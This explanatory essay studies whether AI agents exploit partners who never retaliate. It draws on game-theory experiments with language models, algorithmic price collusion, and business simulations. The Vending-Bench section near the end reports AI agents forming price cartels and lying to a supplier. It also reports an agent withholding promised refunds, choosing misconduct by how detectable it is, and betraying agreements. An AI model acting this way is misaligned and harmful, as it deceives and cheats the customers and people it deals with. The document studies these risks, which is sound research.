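Some recent shaping methods build reciprocity into learning. One of them, Advantage Alignment, uses the advantage, which is how much better a move turned out than the player could have expected on average. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which takes the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, multiplies them by its partner's advantage from the current move, and adds the result to the agent's usual training signal. This extra term favours moves that help the partner if recent rounds went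 well for the agent, and moves that hurt the partner if they went badly.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used this method to train language models to cooperate and resist exploitation. These goals make sense for an agent that will meet other agents, but they don't protect AllC, because an agent could cooperate with every reciprocator, defend itself against every defector, and still exploit anyone who never retaliates.

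### Giving the agent a stake in its partner's score

A developer could try to protect AllC by making the agent value each of its partner's points at a fraction w of one of its own. As the discussion of PrudentBot showed, the agent will spare AllC if w is above two thirds. But against AllD, cooperating is worth 5w to the agent and defecting is worth 1 + w, so it will cooperate with a constant defector if w is above one quarter. Any agent that cares enough to spare AllC will therefore also give AllD 5 points every round.

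No fixed value of w lets the agent cooperate with AllC and defect against AllD. In the donation game, it cooperates with both when w is above c/b and with neither when w is below. Its concern for a partner therefore has to depend on how that partner behaves.

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) compared several rewards based on moral theories. Each simulated agent played 10,000 rounds against a fixed partner, and the researchers repeated every pairing 100 times. An agent received 4 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating with a defector. The table shows what the agents had learned to do by the end.

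| What the agent's reward depends on | Against AllC | Against AllD |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score (selfish) | Defects | Defects |
| Both players' combined score (utilitarian) | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Whether it cooperates (kindness) | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Whether it defects on a partner who has just cooperated (deontological) | Cooperates | Defects in about half the runs |
| How equal the two scores are (equality) | Cooperates | Defects |

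The selfish agent exploited AllC in every run, but it also always defected against tit-for-tat, so it wasn't a reciprocator. Steady cooperation with tit-for-tat would have earned it 3 points a round instead of 2. Simple learners often miss the benefits of reciprocity, and then they exploit AllC without cooperating with each other.

The utilitarian agent let AllD exploit it because the two players together earn 5 points when one defects and only 4 when both do. Garcia Segura and colleagues ran into the same problem when they considered rewarding their shaper with both players' combined score, because the game then favoured the shaper cooperating while its partner defected.

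The equality agent was the only one that both cooperated with AllC and reliably defected against AllD. Either choice makes the two scores equal and gives it the maximum reward of 1, while the opposite choice in either case gives it 0.4. But mutual defection also makes the scores equal, so the agent has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation. Two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs, as did an equality agent paired with tit-for-tat.

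The deontological agent has a simpler weakness. It loses 5 points of reward for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and gets nothing otherwise. AllD always defects, so the agent never risks the penalty against it. Both actions earn the same reward, and the agent plays at random.

Adding the agent's own score to this reward would fix that in principle. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, any penalty above 2 points makes cooperating with AllC better than defecting. Defecting against AllD still earns 1 point instead of 0. Tennant and colleagues proposed studying mixtures of selfish and moral rewards as a next step.

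Deciding when to apply the penalty is a harder problem. In the game, the training program has a record of who cooperated. A developer training an agent to negotiate would have to recognise when the agent had cheated an honest customer, and any cheating they missed would go unpunished.

A penalty for betrayal can also lead an agent to choose partners who exploit it. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), groups of 16 simulated agents chose their own partners after seeing everyone's last move. Deontological agents, which were penalized for betrayal, quickly learned to cooperate nearly all the time, but they often chose aggressive partners, who exploited them. Their reward may explain this, since an agent can't be penalized for betraying a partner who always defects. When half the group was deontological, about 60%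 of moves were cooperative, compared with about 70% when half was utilitarian or rewarded for kindness. Selfish agents mostly kept defecting whichever type was in the majority, although they cooperated nearly 40% of the time when equality agents were the majority.

### The Bayesian reciprocator

Another way to make concern depend on the partner is to have the agent infer what kind of partner it has. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a simulated agent that does this, called the Bayesian reciprocator. It values its partner's points in proportion to its belief that the partner is another Bayesian reciprocator:

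value = own points + (belief that the partner is the same type) × partner's points

The agent starts with a belief of one half and updates it after every move using Bayes' rule, based on how likely each type of partner would have been to make that move. The main alternatives are a selfish type, which generalises AllD, and an altruistic type, which generalises AllC by always valuing other players' points as much as its own.

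This protects the agent well against selfish partners. It usually identifies them within a few rounds, its belief falls towards zero, and it stops helping them. In evolutionary simulations with all three types, Bayesian reciprocators became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. They also did better than AllC, AllD, tit-for-tat, Pavlov and an extortioner in nearly every version of the prisoner's dilemma that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested.

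Altruists are safe from exploitation only while the agent thinks they may be reciprocators like itself. Suppose a player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. A Bayesian reciprocator does this whenever it believes the chance that its partner is also a reciprocator is above one third, so it helps at first. An altruist helps too, so the agent remains unsure which type it has met and keeps cooperating.

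But suppose Bob, a Bayesian reciprocator, accidentally refuses to help on his first turn, and Alice helps him anyway. Another Bayesian reciprocator would probably have concluded that Bob was selfish and refused in return, so Alice is almost certainly an altruist. At the 2.5% error rate used in many of the simulations, Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator like him falls from 50% to about 2.5%. He will then help her only if she gains at least 40 times what he loses by helping.

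Bob is more forgiving later in a relationship. If he refused to help after many rounds of mutual help, another Bayesian reciprocator would attribute the refusal to error and keep helping, so Bob would learn little about Alice's type if she kept helping.

Altruists were worse off when Bayesian reciprocators could watch other players' games. The reciprocators recognised altruists sooner because they saw them helping players already known to be selfish.

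Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" and suggest that its principles could help build more cooperative AI. An AI agent built this way could treat people fairly if they cooperated conditionally, because it compares only how each side values others' welfare. It would still exploit the most generous people once it identified them. A developer could change this by having the agent add together its beliefs that the partner is a Bayesian reciprocator or an altruist. It would then help both and still refuse selfish partners, much as Gauthier's constrained maximiser does.

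## How do language models treat a partner who always cooperates?

Most of the trained agents described so far learned from points alone. Language models also learn from human writing and from training to be helpful, so researchers can't predict from the payoffs alone how a model will treat an unconditional cooperator (AllC) and have to test it. In laboratory games, some models have exploited AllC and others have cooperated with it in every round. Small changes in a model's instructions can also change what it does.

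### A model that works out that its partner never retaliates

The most detailed evidence of exploitation comes from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), which studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a freely downloadable, mid-sized model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five partners: AllC, AllD, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a partner that chose at random. Before each move, it saw the payoffs and the results of the last ten rounds. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round and didn't reveal the partner's strategy.

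In one game against AllC, the model cooperated for seven rounds, defected in round 8 and never cooperated again. It finished with 136 points, and AllC finished with 21. If the model had kept cooperating, each would have finished with 90.

When the model first defected in that game, it could not have known that its partner was AllC, because tit-for-tat or grim trigger would also have cooperated for those seven rounds. Defecting could still have been a reasonable gamble for a player who cared only about points. With a 70% chance of another round after each one, defecting from then on gains about 6.7 points on average against AllC and loses about 2.7 against grim trigger. If those are the only two possibilities, defecting gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of AllC is above two in seven. AllC kept cooperating after the first defection, which gave the model better evidence of its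 partner's strategy.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues wanted to know whether the model defected because it had identified its partner's strategy. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked it, as multiple-choice questions, which of the five strategies the partner was using and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each option to see which answers it favored before it finished reasoning. They also deleted sentences one at a time to see which ones affected the rest of the reasoning.

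In round 14 of a game against AllC, a partner that always cooperates, the model restated the prompt for ten sentences. It then noted that its partner had cooperated in almost all rounds, and the probability it gave to the partner being AllC began to rise. It reread the history several times before writing, "So regardless of my choice, the opponent has always Cooperated." Within about five sentences after that, its probability of defecting rose sharply, and it stayed high.

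In other games against AllC, the model's answer about its partner also settled first, typically 40% of the way through its reasoning, and its answer about its own move settled only at 98%. Reasoning also made exploitation much more likely, raising the model's average probability of defecting against AllC from 27% before it had written anything to 83% by the end.

This model is harder to call an exploiting reciprocator when we look at how it plays against the other partners. The table shows its average probability of defecting at the end of its reasoning.

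| Partner | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 21–30 | Best long-run reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 60% | 98% | Defect |
| Random | 75% | 93% | Defect |
| Grim trigger | 63% | 93% | Cooperate, unless already triggered |
| Tit-for-tat | 55% | 73% | Cooperate |

The model ended up defecting against nearly every partner, including those with whom it would have earned more by cooperating. As mutual defections built up against tit-for-tat, it increasingly misidentified that partner as one that always defects (AllD). When it identified tit-for-tat correctly, which it did only about half the time, it tended to cooperate. Given its identifications, its choices were therefore close to those of an exploiting reciprocator. A model that chose in the same way but identified its partners more accurately would cooperate with tit-for-tat and exploit a partner that always cooperates (AllC).

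The wording of the prompt limits what the experiment can show. It described the partner as a "fixed opponent" and asked which action "best serves your long-run interest". Against AllC, the correct answer is to defect. The partner was a simple program, so defecting harmed nobody, and the prompt gave the model no reason to value its partner's points. The experiment shows that a fairly small model can recognise a partner who never retaliates and will take advantage of it when prompted to pursue its own interest, but not that the model would cheat a trusting customer.

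Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to spot exploitation. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is inclined to produce later. The lens found words related to exploitation in about 23% of reasoning segments against AllC, compared with 14% against AllD. It found words related to punishment less often against AllC than against tit-for-tat. Many of the ideas it detected never appeared in the written reasoning. However, the lens detects single words, so a word like "exploit" could refer to what the model might do to its partner or to what its partner might do to it.

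### Do larger models do the same?

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison of models, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and several games about shared resources. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% of moves for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

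We can't tell from these rates how a model treats AllC, because they combine games against every kind of partner. Even a perfect tit-for-tat player would score well below 100%, since it would defect against AllD. A model that cooperated half the time could be cooperating with reciprocators and exploiting AllC, or cooperating with AllC and defecting against everyone else.

Affonso also reports how each model played the standard prisoner's dilemma against 13 fixed strategies, including AllC. Anthropic's four larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, cooperated with AllC in every round and much less with AllD. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash exploited AllC, but they rarely cooperated with any strategy, so they behaved more like AllD than like exploiting reciprocators.

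The larger Claude models played only one game each against AllC, but their results still differ sharply from those of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, whose model had a 60% chance of defecting against AllC even in the first ten rounds. The difference could come from the models or the prompts. Affonso told models the rules and the number of rounds, and labelled the two choices with neutral letters, whereas Tirapongprasert and colleagues asked about the model's long-run interest and labelled the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect".

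How models play the last round may also indicate how they would treat AllC. Affonso's prompts stated that the game would last ten rounds, so no partner could retaliate against cheating in round 10, which made every partner as safe to cheat as AllC. The table shows how often four models cooperated across all partners and ten-round cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
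| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate in the last round was zero, so it almost certainly defected against AllC then too. One defection at the end isn't exploitation, but the sudden change suggests that Gemini 3 Pro had been cooperating because of what would happen in later rounds. A player that cooperates only for that reason would have no reason to continue with AllC once it had worked out that AllC never retaliates.

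Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9. It defected in 43% of last rounds, but probably in response to how its partners had behaved. Across all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. Affonso suggests that the larger Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

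Results for one model are a poor guide to how its successors will behave. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Developers have released newer models since Affonso's tests, and those may treat AllC differently.

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, also included AllC in a tournament with more than 200 other strategies. They found that language models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative partners, which fits the results for the larger Claude models. The study is weaker evidence, though, because it gives results for language models as a group, and its statements about whether they adapted faster or slower than the ten human participants are contradictory.

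### What happens after a first defection

A model that cooperates in every round with AllC, a partner who always cooperates, may still start exploiting it after a single mistake, like one of the strategies that Harper and colleagues trained.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked models directly what they would do after each possible outcome of the previous round, including one in which the model had defected while its partner cooperated. They labeled the two choices L and R, didn't name the game, and asked each model each question 50 times.

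All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they differed greatly after exploiting their partner. The last column of the table, calculated from their answers, shows how many more times each model would defect against AllC, on average, after one accidental defection in a long game with no further mistakes.

| Model | Cooperated after exploiting its partner | Further defections against AllC |
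|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 times out of 50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49 out of 50 | Almost none |
| GPT-5 | 27 out of 50 | About 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 out of 50 | About 49 |
| GPT-4o | 0 out of 50 | No end |

A mistake by AllC could have the same effect. Every model except Llama always defected in the round after its partner defected against it. AllC would be cooperating again in that round, so the model would be exploiting a cooperator. Claude Sonnet 4 would go back to cooperating in the next round, while GPT-4o would never do so.

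GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger. In a long game with rare mistakes, a grim trigger player that remembers one round exploits a partner who always cooperates about two thirds of the time, compared with half for Pavlov. But two such grim trigger players stop cooperating with each other after a single mistake, and they recover only if both cooperate by accident in the same round.

Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closer to an exploiting reciprocator. It cooperated after mutual defection 21 times out of 50, so two copies would return to mutual cooperation about ten rounds after a mistake. With AllC, which always cooperates, the same mistake would lead to about 50 rounds of exploitation. The 50-round estimate is imprecise because it depends on a single cooperative answer out of 50.

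These calculations also assume that the models would play a full game the way they answered questions about a single round. A model that could see the whole history might detect that AllC never retaliates, and could then exploit it more or treat it better. When Pal and colleagues had the five models play each other for ten rounds with the full history, no model defected by accident and cooperation never broke down. When the researchers told the models that the tenth round was the last, GPT-5 defected in that round and the other four still cooperated.

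*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports what models did after real defections. Its tournaments mixed language models with standard strategies, but not AllC, which always cooperates, and the models were told to maximize their total score. In one tournament, three models played each other, a program that guessed its opponents' strategies, and a random player. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. But after defecting while the other player cooperated, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in the next round 65% of the time, GPT-4o mini 32% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 16%.

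A model that keeps defecting in this situation may be trying to exploit its partner, or it may expect the partner to retaliate for its last defection, as most of the partners could. A tournament without AllC, the strategy that always cooperates, can't distinguish between these motives.

In another of their tournaments, the trusting partner was a language model, GPT-4o mini, which cooperated in 95.7% of its moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2%. Each game had a 75% chance of ending after every round, which left little time for retaliation. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out. But Gemini defected against almost everyone, so it did not single out the trusting players.

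### How much depends on the instructions

Pal and colleagues repeated their questions after adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then defected almost every time, whatever had happened before. Llama adopted grim trigger, and GPT-5 adopted a variant of Pavlov. The first three models would therefore exploit AllC from the start, and Llama and GPT-5 would do so after a mistake, at least for a while.

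The prompt "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" had the opposite effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o cooperated after every outcome. The other three did too, except in some cases when their partner had just exploited them. Under the original prompt, GPT-4o had never returned to cooperation after exploiting a partner, so its earlier behavior was a default that a few words could change.

Even vague or purely factual additions to the prompt changed the models' strategies. Claude Sonnet 4 had always gone back to cooperating after exploiting its partner, but when told to "Play like a pro" it played Pavlov, which cooperates with copies of itself and keeps exploiting AllC after a mistake. Llama had gone back to cooperating 49 times out of 50, but it switched to grim trigger when the prompt included the probability that the game would end after each round. A developer could easily add either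 sentence without meaning to affect how a model treats trusting partners.

Buscemi, Le and Han (2026) examine two further influences, the size of the stakes and the language of the prompt. They train classifiers to recognise which standard strategy a model is following, rather than counting cooperative moves. This helps here because a model with a high cooperation rate could be following AllC, tit-for-tat or Pavlov, and of these only Pavlov exploits AllC.

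Encouraging a model to think further ahead may not protect a partner who always cooperates. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested small open models against the extortionate and generous strategies that Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had used with people. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating after their partners took advantage of them. Models trained to reason tended to pursue immediate points and lose the benefits of cooperation. Reminding these models to maximize total points over all rounds made several of them more reciprocal.

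That reminder could help a model cooperate with partners who retaliate. But if a model has recognised that its partner never retaliates, thinking about the long run gives it a stronger reason to keep defecting.

The firm that deploys an agent writes its instructions, and the person who trusts the agent may never see them. An instruction to maximize revenue is closer to "Maximize your own number of points" than to the version that forbids exploitation. It is unknown how closely behaviour in these games predicts behaviour in real sales, because a real customer's trust and losses are described in words rather than points.

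### Trusting partners or human partners?

In their main prompts, the researchers never told the model that its partner was a person. Pal and colleagues described the partner as "another agent", Affonso as "another player", and Tirapongprasert and colleagues as an "opponent". A model might treat people better than these partners because developers train it to help people, or worse if it favoured other AI systems.

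An experiment could vary both the partner's label and behaviour. Varying only the label might not distinguish a preference for AI from a readiness to exploit trusting people. The table shows three patterns that could appear once the model has had time to recognise its partner's strategy.

| Type of model | AllC labelled human | AllC labelled AI | Tit-for-tat labelled human | Tit-for-tat labelled AI |
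|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits anyone who never retaliates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Favours AI partners | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Exploits only trusting people | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

All three models would exploit a person who always cooperated. A person could protect themselves from the models in the first and last rows by becoming willing to retaliate, but this wouldn't help against a model that defected against everyone labelled human.

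An agent can favour AI without exploiting humans. If a purchasing agent preferred product descriptions written by AI, human sellers would lose business, but the agent could still deal honestly with every seller it chose.

A model may also cooperate more with AI partners without favouring them. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with copies of themselves, so their apparent special treatment of copies came from expecting the partner to choose as they did.

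This expectation can make cooperation worthwhile even in a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a model believes that, whichever choice it makes, its partner will make the same one with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 3p points on average, and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

AllC cooperates whatever the model does, so the model can't justify cooperating with it by reasoning that both players will make the same choice. If models expected other AI systems, but not people, to choose as they did, they could cooperate with each other and defect against people without preferring AI. To detect such a preference, an experiment would have to change whether the partner is labeled as an AI or a person without changing how likely the model thinks the partner is to choose as it does.

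Models might also favour their own group if they were competing with another one. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this with six AI agents. They drew on the theory that repeated meetings and competition between groups together sustain cooperation. In one version, all six agents played each other as individuals. In another, they were split into two teams of three and played only their rivals. The combined version kept the teams, but agents played both teammates and rivals.

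Tonini and Galke tested three models. Two of them, Qwen3 and Phi-4, cooperated most in the combined version. They were also more cooperative in the first round against a partner whose identity and team the prompt did not reveal. The third, Cogito, was especially cooperative when it played only rivals, and the researchers suspect that it understood the game less well.

The higher cooperation in the combined version doesn't show that the agents treated outsiders better. None of an agent's partners were teammates in the rivals-only version, but two of its five partners were in the combined version, so even an unidentified partner had a 40% chance of being a teammate. The instructions also differed. Agents had to maximize their personal score in the individual version, their team's score in the rivals-only version, and both in the combined version. An agent could therefore have cooperated with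 its teammates because their points counted towards the goal in its prompt, rather than out of loyalty.

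## Have AI agents cooperated with each other at people's expense?

In the laboratory games, a language model that exploited a trusting partner took points from a short program. When sellers' software agents cooperate with each other, customers can lose money. Price fixing is the closest economic parallel to an exploiting reciprocator, because the sellers don't undercut each other and the buyers pay more.

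High prices alone don't show that the agents behaved like exploiting reciprocators. Three tests help to tell:

- Reciprocity: did each agent cooperate only as long as the others did?
- Targeting: did the agents treat trusting people worse than people who could retaliate?
- Principal's goal: were the agents pursuing the goal that their owner had given them?

An agent that passes the tests of reciprocity and targeting is an exploiting reciprocator. If it was also following its owner's goal, better instructions may be enough to stop it.

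### What two sellers gain by not competing

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market that later researchers have reused. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm considers only its profit in the current round, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. The table shows the left-hand firm's profit per round, calculated from the model's demand formula for a market of 100 potential sales.

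| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.92 | 34 | 12 |
| Charge 1.47 | 37 | 22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging the monopoly price. Against a rival charging 1.92, the most profitable price for a single round is about 1.66, which earns 41. This is a smaller cut than the one in the table.

When both firms move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, buyers lose about 39 a round, more than the roughly 23 the firms gain in combined profit. Part of that loss falls on people who stop buying, as total sales drop from about 94 units to 73. The buyers in this model compare prices and can choose not to buy, so they aren't unconditional cooperators (AllC). But they never punish a seller for past prices, because they respond only to current ones.

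### How software learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a Q-learning program, a simple kind of reinforcement learner. It keeps a table with an estimate of how much each price will earn in the long run, given the prices both firms charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

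new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The learning rate α sets how fast new results replace old ones, and δ, the weight on the future, was 0.95. The programs set prices at random at first and gradually experimented less. They started with no information about the market, couldn't communicate, and had no instruction to collude.

They nonetheless learned to keep prices high. Their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

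To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In the next round, the rival cut its own price by about 13% (for example, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54), and the first program also charged a low price. Both then raised their prices again, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

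Two Pavlov players recover from an accidental defection in much the same way. Grim trigger never appeared in these simulations. The programs kept experimenting while they learned, so a strategy that never returned to high prices after a price cut would soon have left both firms stuck at low prices.

The programs therefore pass the reciprocity test. They fail the targeting test because each firm charges everyone the same price, so a careful shopper pays as much as a careless one. The programs were also pursuing their principals' goal, since each learned only from its own firm's profit.

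### Collusion or a failure to compete?

Economists disagree about what to call this. Joseph Harrington, whose definition Calvano and colleagues adopt, reserves "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Under that definition, two programs are not colluding if their prices stay high simply because neither has learned that undercutting the other is profitable.

Some earlier experiments probably found that kind of failure. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak reported that Q-learning programs restricted output, which raises prices. But the programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and ignored the future. A program with no memory can't punish anyone, so something other than reciprocity must have kept output down.

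Calvano and colleagues ran the same checks on their own programs, and the results make a simple failure to learn unlikely. Without memory, the programs earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When δ fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 points could have come from rounding prices to the 15 allowed values. In about half the sessions of the main version, each program had also found a best reply to the other's strategy, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of their possible earnings.

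This might not happen in a real market, because the programs learned slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or more than 2,000 years if prices changed once a day. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would leave an untrained program in charge of their prices for even a fraction of that time.

A high price costs shoppers the same whatever its cause, but the cause affects how long the price is likely to last. A better-trained competitor could profit by undercutting two programs that had merely failed to learn, but undercutting programs that punish price cuts would be costly.

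### Language models need no training period

Language models don't need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of each firm in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each model received its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, plus notes it had written to itself. It wasn't told that its competitor was also a computer.

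The researchers instructed each model to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". They then added either a warning against actions that would undermine profitability or a note that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the warning, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Yet every time the researchers asked, models given the warning answered that lower prices sell more, even though their prompt did not include this.

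In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive price, and the firms captured about 43% of the possible gain in profit. That is less than GPT-4 achieved with the same prompt, but GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, still did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

One possible reason is that the models were trying to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised prices by about 0.04 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount.

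The evidence that the models punished price cuts is weaker. With the profitability prompt, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next round. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth of a cent. These estimates come from ordinary price movements, so they may understate the response to a large, deliberate cut. But when the researchers paired models with different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. The models may have kept prices high partly to avoid retaliation that would have been mild.

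Other experiments give clearer signs that a language model's cooperation depends on having a partner that responds. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two similar language models readily kept prices high together, but a language model paired with a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error, did not. The language model tried to signal cooperation through its prices, but the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the signals, and the language model then switched to defensive pricing. The paper suggests that regulators could encourage competing firms to use different kinds of pricing software.

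Sellers can also cooperate by dividing up a market to avoid competing. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which firms run by language models did this without communicating directly, each specialising in certain products.

None of these sellers singled out trusting buyers, so they fail the targeting test, as the Q-learning programs did. They were pursuing the profit goal in their prompts, but a merchant who wrote such a prompt might not have intended to fix prices. When asked in October 2024 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, ChatGPT said it would not. Fish and colleagues also told GPT-4 that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, but the average price barely changed, and the model's plans mentioned price wars more often.

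Evidence from real markets concerns older pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software. One would expect this if the programs were cooperating, since a program can't cooperate alone. The finding doesn't show what strategies the programs used. Drivers also paid the same price whether or not they trusted the station.

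Pricing software can also benefit buyers. Fisher (2025), an antitrust lawyer, reports arguments that it makes rents fall faster in a downturn, and that better forecasts could lead members of a cartel to cheat when they expect high demand. Higher margins at one set of petrol stations therefore don't establish how the software affects buyers elsewhere.

### Cartels among vending machines

Agents in the pricing experiments could communicate only through prices, but in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs, agents can also email each other. Each agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, competing with other agents at the same location. It orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers. The Vending-Bench prompt includes the instruction to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance".

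In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 used those emails to organise a cartel. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, the model recruited all three of its competitors and fixed prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought from no one else, and got a 40% discount.

Claude cheated its customers more directly when they asked for refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar. Claude agreed to a refund, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". When Claude reviewed its year, it listed refund avoidance among its successful strategies.

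*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) found that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models but still joined price-fixing agreements. After one agreement, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price, and promised to keep its own price up if they restored theirs. This explicit reciprocity is much easier to see than the small price movements in the experiments by Fish and colleagues.

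In the five Arena runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude.

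In one run, Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model chose which misconduct to avoid based on how easily it could be detected, rather than how much harm it did. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished the Arena behind both of its rivals.

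In July 2026 the agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that they knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, writes that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

The incentive to undercut the other sellers was large. If customers always choose the cheapest drink and split evenly when prices are equal, three sellers at $2.15 each make an average of about 22 cents per customer. A seller who drops to $2.14 gets every customer and makes 64 cents on each until the others respond. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

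The models differ on the reciprocity test. Opus 4.8 offered to cooperate for as long as its rivals did. Sol defected against rivals who had just agreed to cooperate, more like a defector that used a promise to find victims. The agents who trusted too easily in that episode were other AI systems.

It is less clear whether the agents targeted people who trusted them unconditionally. Cartel prices applied to every customer. The customers who lost their refunds weren't blindly trusting, since they had noticed a problem and complained, but they had no effective way to make the agent pay them. That left them open to cheating, as an AllC player is, because it cooperates whatever the other player does. The runs did not compare these customers with ones who could retaliate, so we can't tell whether the agents would have treated those customers better.

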